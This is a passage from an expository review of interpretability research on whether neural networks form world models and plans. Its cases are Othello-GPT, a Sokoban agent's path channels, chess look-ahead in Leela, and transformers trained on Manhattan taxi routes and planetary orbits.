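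This is some evidence of a common format, but the saving in parameters makes it look stronger than it is. A probe compares the three options for a square with one another, so it needs only two directions per square, and linear probes could manage with 65,536 parameters. Each square's code still needed 52 numbers, not far short of the 64 that would let every square vary independently. Lee and colleagues also found that the codes for neighbouring squares form a surface that follows the rows and columns of the board, but Li and colleagues had seen a jumbled version of the grid even in probes of an untrained network. The combined edits are better evidence, though edits made with ordinary linear probes worked about as well, and the researchers searched for suitable edit strengths separately for each test position.

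Networks that learn two games provide stronger support for a shared board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) mixed ordinary Othello with variants, including one in which a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards. Probes trained on one game could edit the board of the other nearly as well as that game's own probes, whereas one might expect two separate encodings if each game's rules produced their own set of unconnected results. The encodings differed mainly for squares on which the two games often disagree.

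A small group of components in the fourth and fifth layers determined which game's rules the model applied. Chawla and colleagues steered these components in positions that could have come from either game, and measured the probability on moves that were legal in only one. Moves legal in ordinary Othello received 0.48 of that probability without steering, 0.68 with steering in one direction and 0.01 with steering in the other. Steering a similar component nearby had no such effect.

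In another experiment, researchers trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a copy in which every square had a different name. A single rotation of the activations, applied at almost any layer, was enough for the network to continue an ordinary game with the right moves for the renamed one. So the encoding has a structure that does not depend on the names of the squares. Local rules may still produce and read the encoding, but different sets of rules can share its structure.

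### Tracking a game and understanding it

Philosophical accounts have drawn larger conclusions from Othello-GPT. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling example of an internal model of something outside the network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says it has a hidden internal model of both the rules and the board. Gupta and Pruthi call the original result a landmark but deny that having such a model amounts to human-like understanding. They leave open whether AI systems might come to understand in some other way.

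Besides the domino computer, Gupta and Pruthi discuss mathematical proofs. A system that represents each line of a proof and the rule leading to the next can verify the proof. According to Henri Poincaré, most people also want to know why the steps come in this order before they say they understand. Many mathematicians can check Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares, but struggle to say why anyone would think of its central construction. The third case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons jump between fixed orbits. Someone could picture the jumps accurately without knowing that Bohr introduced them to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

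The same argument applies to Othello. An opponent can never flip a disc in a corner, because a corner square has no neighbours on opposite sides, so corners are valuable. A network could encode every disc and list every legal move without representing the value of corners. Othello-GPT was trained on random games, and predicting moves in those games doesn't require knowing that value.

A defender of world models could reply that a model can also represent the value of a corner or the primality of 641, just as Karvonen's network represents the skill of the players. Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply and object that a framework in which anything can count as a state explains less and becomes hard to refute. This is a fair objection to the general claim that understanding consists in having a world model. It is weaker against a specific claim, such as that a network represents player skill,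 because probes and interventions can show such a claim to be false. Their argument therefore limits what can be concluded from finding a board inside a network, but does not cast doubt on the finding.

### What would count as prediction

The board probes read the current position, so the board encoding is a state representation. Gupta and Pruthi describe the Othello result as a sign that the network simulates both the states of the game and the transitions between them, but the experiments support only the claim about states. Chawla and colleagues, who call the encoding a world model, explicitly distinguish it from a model that predicts what follows an action.

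Two other findings come closer to prediction, but neither shows that the network represents a future board. Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped, though these flips have already happened. Removing this signal for one disc usually changed the predicted moves as if the disc had not flipped. The list of legal moves also carries a little information about the future, since a move is legal only if it would trap a disc. But the network can encode that a move would trap a disc without representing the board that would result.

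In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) argue that decoding states reveals little about how a network represents the way a game changes. They inserted three kinds of illegal move: on an occupied square, on an empty square where the move traps nothing, and out of turn. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the three kinds. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A different way of representing the activations raised this to about 75. The researchers leave causal tests to later work. Even a perfect detector would show only that the network registers a broken rule, not that it predicts what a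 legal move will do.

A network's purpose is also not enough to show what it represents. In IRIS, one of the video-game models that Zhang probed, the transformer that predicts the next frame encoded the ball's horizontal position hardly better than the component that compresses the current frame. Zhang suggests that the transformer deals mainly with change over time, which probes on single frames cannot fully assess.

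A direct test on Othello-GPT would take a position and try to read from the activations the board that each of several legal moves would produce, before any of them is played. The score should count only the squares that change. A move that flips two discs alters three of the 64 squares, so a probe that copied the present board would get about 95 per cent of the squares right. Researchers could then edit one disc in the encoded present board and check whether the predicted board for each move changes as the rules require for that move. Othello-GPT might well fail, since its training did not require it to look beyond the next legal move. It is also poorly suited to testing whether predictions guide choices, because that requires an agent with a reason to prefer one outcome to another, and Othello-GPT learned to treat all legal moves as equally likely.

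## Planning inside a Sokoban agent

For an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, unlike for Othello-GPT, some outcomes are better than others, because a single bad move may make a level unsolvable. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers studied how such an agent chooses its moves, starting with its behaviour and eventually examining individual weights.

### A game with no way back

In Sokoban, the player moves around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against a wall can only slide along it.

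Suppose one box stands against a wall, and the only target it can reach is in the corner at the end of that wall. If the player pushes a different box into the corner first, it earns a quick reward but makes the level unsolvable. The mistake may not show until many moves later. A player can avoid it by working out where each box will end up before pushing any of them.

### Behaving like a planner without a built-in model

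Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a model-free agent on Sokoban. Its memory is laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers passes on 32 numbers for every square, making 96 board-shaped grids of numbers called channels. A layer updates each square by combining the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours, using small tables of weights called kernels that are the same everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move.

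This design has no component intended to predict what a push will do. The agent learned from reward alone: ten points for finishing a level, one for putting a box on a target, minus one for taking it off, and a small penalty for each step.

After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99 per cent of levels it had never seen. I2A, an agent with a built-in predictive model, solved 84 per cent in the same set-up. The new agent had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues also made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while it continued to compute. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent, although it received no new information during the wait.

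Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by such effects, not by what happens inside the agent. Their tests therefore left open whether the agent compares possible futures or has learned many good habits that work better after a few more rounds of computation.

### Reading the plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the agent's internals. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that this agent would store its plan as two facts about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off the square, and which way. Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. For example, if a box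 is going to move two squares right and then one up, the second fact is "right" for its present square and the next one, "up" for the square after that, and "never" for the square where it stops.

The correct value for each square depends on what the agent does in the rest of the level, so Bush and colleagues recorded complete runs and labelled the squares afterwards. They trained linear probes that each received only the 32 numbers a layer stored for one square. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the picture of the board that the agent receives. The probes on the agent's memory did far better in every layer. Adding the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

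Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and ran similar probes on the hardest levels. Most squares have the value "never", so they used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The probes scored 86.4 out of 100 for the directions of boxes and 72.3 for the agent's steps. The box probe was more than 90 per cent accurate even for pushes 50 steps ahead. Every network has to compute its next move, so a probe that predicted only that move would be no evidence of planning. For this reason, a checklist for emergent planning in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes predictions over several future steps.

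Bush and colleagues used the probes to draw the agent's plan as arrows on the board and watch it change. Chains of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that an obstacle made impossible, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. These are selected examples, but a measurement over 1,000 levels is consistent with them. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the encoded plan came steadily closer to what the agent later did.

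The plan also explains why the agent benefits from waiting. Bush and colleagues examined the agent at intervals during its first 50 million training steps and found that the better the probes could read a plan, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. At the start of these circles its plan was unusually poor, with an F1 score of 51 compared with 68 at similar moments in other runs, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in 60 per cent or more of levels.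 Most of the circling therefore serves to give the network time to compute.

### Making the agent carry out a planted plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses this plan to choose its moves by building levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent's own walk to the boxes, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set was made from 25 designs in eight orientations.

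The edit was simple. If g stands for the activations at one square and w for the direction the probe uses to recognise a value such as "left", the edited activations are

g′ = g + w.

The researchers marked squares on the short route as "never" and entered the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They left the rest of the long route for the agent to fill in. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

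| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, random edit | Box goes the long way | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked fairly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random directions, so merely disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to divert the agent. The probe's directions did much better in every case. In the examples that Bush and colleagues illustrate, the arrows read from the edited agent also trace the new route well beyond the planted step. This suggests that the agent built a new plan around the edit, so it is better evidence of planning than a changed next move.

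Handmade levels with two clear options are an easy test. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect single moves at 24,000 moments in hard levels, with a more measured edit:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖².

Here h is the activations, p is the probe's direction for the desired move, h · p is the probe's current reading and α is the target reading. The edit raises the reading to α, or changes nothing if the reading is already that high. Edits to a box's direction worked 49.3 per cent of the time. Many of the failed edits called for pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate rose to 82.5 per cent.

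Edits to the agent's own steps succeeded only 7.1 per cent of the time, or 20.7 per cent by the more generous count, which seems to contradict the first column of the table. The results probably differ because the plan for the agent's steps matters only while the agent is walking between boxes. Bush and colleagues had tested such a walk, whereas in the hard levels the agent was often pushing a box.

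When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually worked out a better plan and followed that instead of the planted one. They suggest that editing one square leaves the neighbouring squares encoding the old plan, so the network receives contradictory information.

### From the plan to the weights

Probes and edits show that the agent has a plan that guides it, but not how the agent builds that plan. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels by hand, after correcting for any shift of a square or two between a channel's picture and the real board.

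They labelled 59 of the channels as path channels. Twenty of these represent box paths, ten represent the agent's own path, and 29 combine several directions. A "box right" channel, for example, is strongly active on each square from which a box will move right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later steps, which lets the agent plan two different pushes from the same square at different times. Of the other 37 channels, eight represent the next move, eight mostly mark the targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

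A lesion experiment supported these labels. The researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current board. This disturbs the network less than setting activations to zero throughout. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

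The kernels between these channels build the plan. Suppose seven squares in a row are labelled a to g, with a box on b and a target on f. The box needs four pushes to the right, from b, c, d and e. Kernels that respond to boxes and targets first switch on the "box right" channel at b and e. A forward kernel then extends the activity from b to c, and a backward kernel extends it from e to d. The two halves meet after one extension each, whereas working forwards alone would take three. Other kernels turn the path by passing activity to the channel for a different direction. Their weights are smaller, so the plan tends to turn only when it cannot continue straight.

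When a path reaches a wall, the channel takes a negative value there. The same kernels that extend paths then spread this negative value back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another route develop.

These kernels are the closest thing the agent has to a predictive model. A kernel that moves activity one square to the right encodes what a push to the right does to a box, and the negative values encode that a wall will stop the box. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "world model" for predictive models. By that definition, the Sokoban agent has a partial world model, covering how things move and what blocks them.

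### What settles a conflict between routes

A box may have two routes to its target, such as down then right, or right then down. The channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so a small lead for one route grows until the other disappears. In a level with two equally good routes, the agent settled on one within a couple of steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

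Another experiment showed that the agent does not compare the lengths of routes directly. The researchers started a level with two half-built routes in the agent's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven. The agent took the longer route when each needed two more squares to reach the target, but took the shorter one when the longer route needed three more and the shorter needed two. The agent usually prefers short routes because, in ordinary levels, they take less time to complete.

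Whether this amounts to search depends on what counts as evaluating a plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. They found no internal value for each plan, and the waiting time a level needed did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, would examine. The later work did find rival routes and a mechanism that picks between them by rejecting routes that run into walls and otherwise favouring the one that connects first or most strongly. That satisfies the definition Bush and colleagues used, though it is a cruder evaluation than MuZero's search, which estimates a value for every sequence of moves it simulates.

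Taufeeque and colleagues go further in the 2025 paper, arguing that the agent is the first clear example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues an objective of its own through internal optimisation. They say this objective differs from the training reward because the path channels leave out the penalty for each step. The difference is real but harmless here. A sceptic could also object that the strength of a path is too simple a quantity to call an objective.

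### How much of the network the account covers

Researchers tested the account by editing the channels. Changing the path channels for boxes redirected the agent 86.3 per cent of the time, against 82.5 per cent using the earlier probes. For the agent's own steps, edits to the path channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent using the probes. The probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Edits to the channels for the next move succeeded about 99 per cent of the time, but this is weak evidence about planning because those channels are the last stage before the output.

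To test how the agent abandons a dead end, the researchers found moments in 512 levels when part of a path faded next to a negative value, and changed that value to positive. The path then persisted in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions. In one level they examined closely, the altered agent planned a route through a wall.

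The account also explained why the network could fail on boards much larger than the 10 × 10 training boards, where paths faded before they could connect. Based on this explanation, the researchers multiplied by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the paths. The network then solved a 40 × 40 version of a level that it had previously failed at 30 × 30, although they had to replace its output stage, which only fits the original board size. Larger multipliers could trap the plan in a loop. Four more networks trained from different random weights developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

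Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reconstruction. It best explains how the agent finds a route for a single box. It explains less about how the agent handles boxes that get in one another's way, which cause much of Sokoban's difficulty. It does not explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the plan for no good reason.

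### Could the agent be recalling patterns?

The agent trained on 900,000 levels, so it may have memorized many fragments of solutions and learned to combine them. Its success on new levels does not rule this out, because new levels are made of familiar corners and corridors. Decoding its future moves with a probe does not rule it out either, because a recalled solution would also contain future moves.

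The two explanations predict different results when researchers change the process that produces the solution. Weakening the signal for a wall should produce a poorer match or a different stored route if the agent retrieves routes, but the route should continue through the wall if the agent builds it step by step. The route did continue through the wall. Recalling good solutions also wouldn't explain a preference for a 13-square route over a seven-square one, whereas step-by-step construction predicts that preference when both routes are equally close to completion. The plan's gradual improvement while the agent stands still also fits step-by-step construction. For routes of single boxes, researchers therefore have evidence that distinguishes planning from recall.

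The kernels are simple local rules learned from experience, similar to those researchers found in Othello-GPT. Their combined effect is a plan because the network applies the same few rules repeatedly, and the outcome depends on the layout of the whole board. That answers the objection for finding routes. For deciding the order in which to move several boxes, a good test would use pairs of levels that look the same around the first box but differ further away, so that the usual first push is right in one level but makes the other unsolvable. The closest evidence comes from levels the agent solves only after six waiting steps. Without the wait, it tends to get its first box onto a target about four steps too early. Extra computation evidently helps the agent avoid mistakes that look like good moves, but nobody has traced how.

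Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network that plays Sokoban, and in the same kind of agent playing a version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban agent had the advantage of a memory shaped like the board, which suits extending paths from square to square and makes those paths easy for people to see.

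### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports related behaviour in a much larger network. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a tree search. The researchers removed the search and studied only the network, which has 109 million parameters and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight move.

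For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. In log odds, this effect was more than three times that of the most important other square, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

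A component in layer 12 carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one of its connections to zero did more harm than removing the other 4,095 together. Other components follow the way a particular piece moves. Blocking the ones that carry information about what a rook on h4 could do in one puzzle, or the equivalent in others, strongly reduced the network's preference for the right move in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe of a network with random weights.

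These results concern one line of play in puzzles chosen because they seem to require look-ahead. The objection about recall is harder to dismiss here, since a memorised combination would include its third move. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, partly addressed this by using puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as one would expect if it considers both.

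Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but those of the seventh were faint. Which components mattered depended on the type of position. The component in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less otherwise. This variation could mean that the network has one method with several specialised parts, or a collection of methods for familiar kinds of tactic.

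A plan can also influence a network without determining its output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each layer's activations through Leela's output stage to see which move ranked highest at that point. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The third move's square was unusually important, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

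Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When they shifted the activations at layer 13 towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

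In one puzzle, a forced checkmate in two, the network gave the right move a probability of only 5.8 per cent. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the third move lowered that probability to 1.0 per cent. The network was therefore still using its look-ahead, but other influences outweighed it.

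## Good predictions without a coherent model: taxi routes and planetary orbits

A network can be right almost every time without a coherent model of what it is predicting. Keyon Vafa and co-authors looked for such cases in two studies, one of taxi routes and one of planetary orbits. In both, the networks predicted very well but seemed to have poor models of the system behind the data. Researchers who later examined the same networks, or similar ones, came to more mixed conclusions.

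### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gives the starting junction, the destination and then every turn as a compass direction. The networks learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing the street map, which has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets.

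One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. A second learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, for which the researchers randomly changed the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks through the city.

All three networks did well by the usual measures. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal almost every time, and a linear probe identified the taxi's current junction at least 91 per cent of the time. Between 96 and 99 per cent of their routes for new trips were valid. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

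### Two tests on a map with four junctions

A small example shows why legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Suppose four junctions form a square, with A in the north-west, B in the north-east, C in the south-west and D in the south-east. Two-way streets join A to B, B to D, and D to C, but no street joins A to C. The only legal turn at both A and C is then east. A taxi can go west or south from B, and west or north from D.

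A network could always propose a legal turn here by tracking only whether the taxi is on the west or east side and sending it to the other. It would score 100 per cent without encoding whether the taxi is in the north or south.

The map is a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each permitted symbol. Here the states are junctions and the symbols are turns, though in the real data a state also includes the destination. The Myhill–Nerode theorem shows that once duplicate states are merged, any two states differ in which sequences of symbols they permit. No single turn distinguishes A from C, but the sequence "east, south" does, because it is legal only from A. Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea.

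The compression test compares two routes that end in the same state. From A, the routes "east" and "east, south, north" both end at B, so the same continuations should be possible after each. If a network accepts "south, west" after one route but rejects it after the other, it fails the test for that pair. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every turn in it a probability above 0.01.

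The distinction test compares two routes that end in different states, such as "east, west", which returns to A, and "east, south, west", which ends at C. It has two scores:

- Recall starts from the shortest continuations that are legal only after the first route, such as "east, south". It is the share of these that the network also accepts only after the first route.
- Precision starts from the shortest continuations that the network accepts only after the first route. It is the share of these that are truly legal only after that route.

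The network that tracks only east and west passes the compression test because it treats all routes ending on the same side alike, but its recall for A and C is zero. A network that memorised every route separately would tend to have better recall but fail the compression test.

### Different routes, different results

Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. At each step, they had a set probability of replacing the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a valid route to the destination. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

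| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The two networks trained on shortest routes did badly on every test. Changing one turn in a hundred spoiled between a third and a half of their routes, and changing one in ten spoiled nearly all of them. The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly and handled most detours, but it failed the compression test half the time.

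The researchers then drew the street map that each network's routes implied. They kept the real junctions and added a false street only when they could not otherwise fit a route onto the map. Even the random-walk network's map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes did not seem to explain how distorted the network's map was.

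Training data also mattered in Othello. A network trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, while one trained on random games did well on both and played almost perfectly through forced detours. The tests also showed that language models of the time were inconsistent. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but it scored only 0.21 on the compression test, in which different sets of clues left the same arrangements open.

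### A good map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and found an accurate map. They averaged the activations for each junction and used these averages to identify the taxi's position. The method was correct at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of junctions.

They also tested whether the network uses this encoding. They took a taxi one move from its destination and changed the network's encoding of its position to a different junction, also one move away but requiring a different turn. The network chose the turn that fitted the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 8 per cent when the edit used random junctions and none without an edit.

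To test whether the network encodes streets, Beckmann and colleagues wrote a junction into its activations, gave it a move and checked which junction's encoding grew most. This was the correct next junction for 76.6 per cent of streets, and the correct junction was among the top five for 93.3 per cent. The network therefore represents where most moves lead as well as the current state. It separately encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed that encoding, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

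The network failed the compression test because its representation of its position became wrong during the continuation, not before it, as the test suggests. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test, and in every pair the activations indicated the correct junction after both routes.

The network sometimes lost track of the taxi's location because the encodings of more than 4,500 junctions overlap in a space of a few hundred dimensions. Normally the signal for the current junction is strong enough to dominate. It weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The signal for a wrong junction can then dominate, and the network proposes a turn that would be legal there. Junctions with the same legal turns have similar encodings, so many of these mix-ups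 still produce a legal turn. Losing track of the location may also explain the tangled map, because the taxi's later turns would fit another part of the city rather than being scattered at random.

When the researchers strengthened the network's representation of the correct position after every move, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Errors in tracking position therefore explain only part of the network's failures, unless the intervention did not fully correct them.

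The original conclusion is better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes. Only 12.7 per cent of junctions in one network and 17.1 per cent in the other passed the 90 per cent threshold, and edits to the encoded position seldom worked. The earlier probe had done much better on these networks, probably because it was trained to separate junctions instead of relying on averages. Both networks did encode the direction of the destination, which helps explain how they found good routes with such a poor map.

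Vafa and colleagues could reply that they defined success by what a network generates. By that definition, a network recovers the map only if it accepts all legal routes and no others, which the random-walk network still doesn't do. But failing to generate the right routes doesn't show that the network's internal map is incoherent.

The training goal can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. On the random-walk data, they scored 0.71 for compression.

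### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested networks by how they adapt to new tasks. Many rules fit a small data set, so a learner has to favour some over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should favour rules that depend on masses, positions and velocities.

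The method, which they call an inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow on the four-junction map. A researcher gives each junction a random label, 0 or 1, trains the network further on a few labelled routes, and sees how it labels other routes. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings. Let m be the network after one round of this training, and let x and x′ be two routes. The two scores are

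R = P( m(x) = m(x′) | same state )

D = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | different states ).

R is high if the network gives routes to the same junction the same label. D is high if the network does not consistently give different junctions the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that an uninformative network scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

For orbits, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then adapted it to 100 small data sets, each based on a simple function of the Newtonian state. The answers were numerical, so they measured how similar the network's answers were for pairs of orbits and compared this with how similar the correct answers were. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

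They also trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

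A light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may have had little chance to learn it. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and gave it part of each test orbit's answers in advance. Symbolic regression still returned an incorrect force law, F ∝ m₁ / eʳ.

These results are good evidence that the adapted network did not use Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it used several separate laws, which is how Vafa and colleagues interpret the five formulas. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, small differences between samples may change which one.

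The same study included Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for R and 0.62 for D, while an identical one with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game had made the network worse at telling boards apart. The researchers found that the trained network tended to group boards with the same legal moves. When they trained another network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, so it had recovered what they call "enough of" the board. They see this as support for the view that Othello-GPT learned a bag of heuristics. The test was narrow, using only 210 ten-move openings, all reorderings of the same moves.

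### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure on orbits to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues predicted each bin's location from the trained network's code for it with an R² of only 0.86. In these codes a circular orbit became a blurry cloud, which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute.

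They trained new transformers on plain coordinates for a simpler set of orbits, adding noise to make the networks robust to their own small errors. The information a linear probe could find depended on how many past positions the network received.

| Past positions received | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. The network that received 100 past positions seems to use Kepler's description, fitting an ellipse to those positions and continuing along it. Its long-range predictions were more accurate than those of the network that received only two positions. An ellipse is a coherent model of an orbit, but a test for Newton's law would not detect it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a model that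 the researcher has specified.

The result for two positions is less remarkable than it looks. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's position r and acceleration a are related by

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a Δt².

A network that holds the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one contains the acceleration, at least roughly, as a weighted sum of those three positions. A linear probe can read such a sum. Liu and colleagues relied on such probes and did not repeat the inductive bias probe, so they have not shown that their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

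### Degrees of belief in the predicted shape

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from random processes they had designed. They worked out what an ideal predictor would need to track and looked for it in the activations.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who sees only the digits doesn't know at first which of the three comes next, so each has a probability of 1/3. The digit 1 could have been the fixed 1 or a random digit that happened to be 1. The first is twice as likely, so after seeing a 1 the observer should give a probability of 2/3 to a random digit coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0. This set of probabilities is a belief state. In general, if η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the new one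 after symbol x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1).

The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from each hidden state to each other one. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries and the new probabilities add up to 1.

Two belief states can give the same probabilities for the next digit and still differ. After "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it is before any digits are seen. But if the next digit is 0, the observer who has seen "1, 0, 0" knows that a 1 must follow, while an observer who has seen only one 0 gives a 1 a probability of 2/3. A good predictor has to distinguish such states for the same reason that a taxi network has to distinguish junctions A and C.

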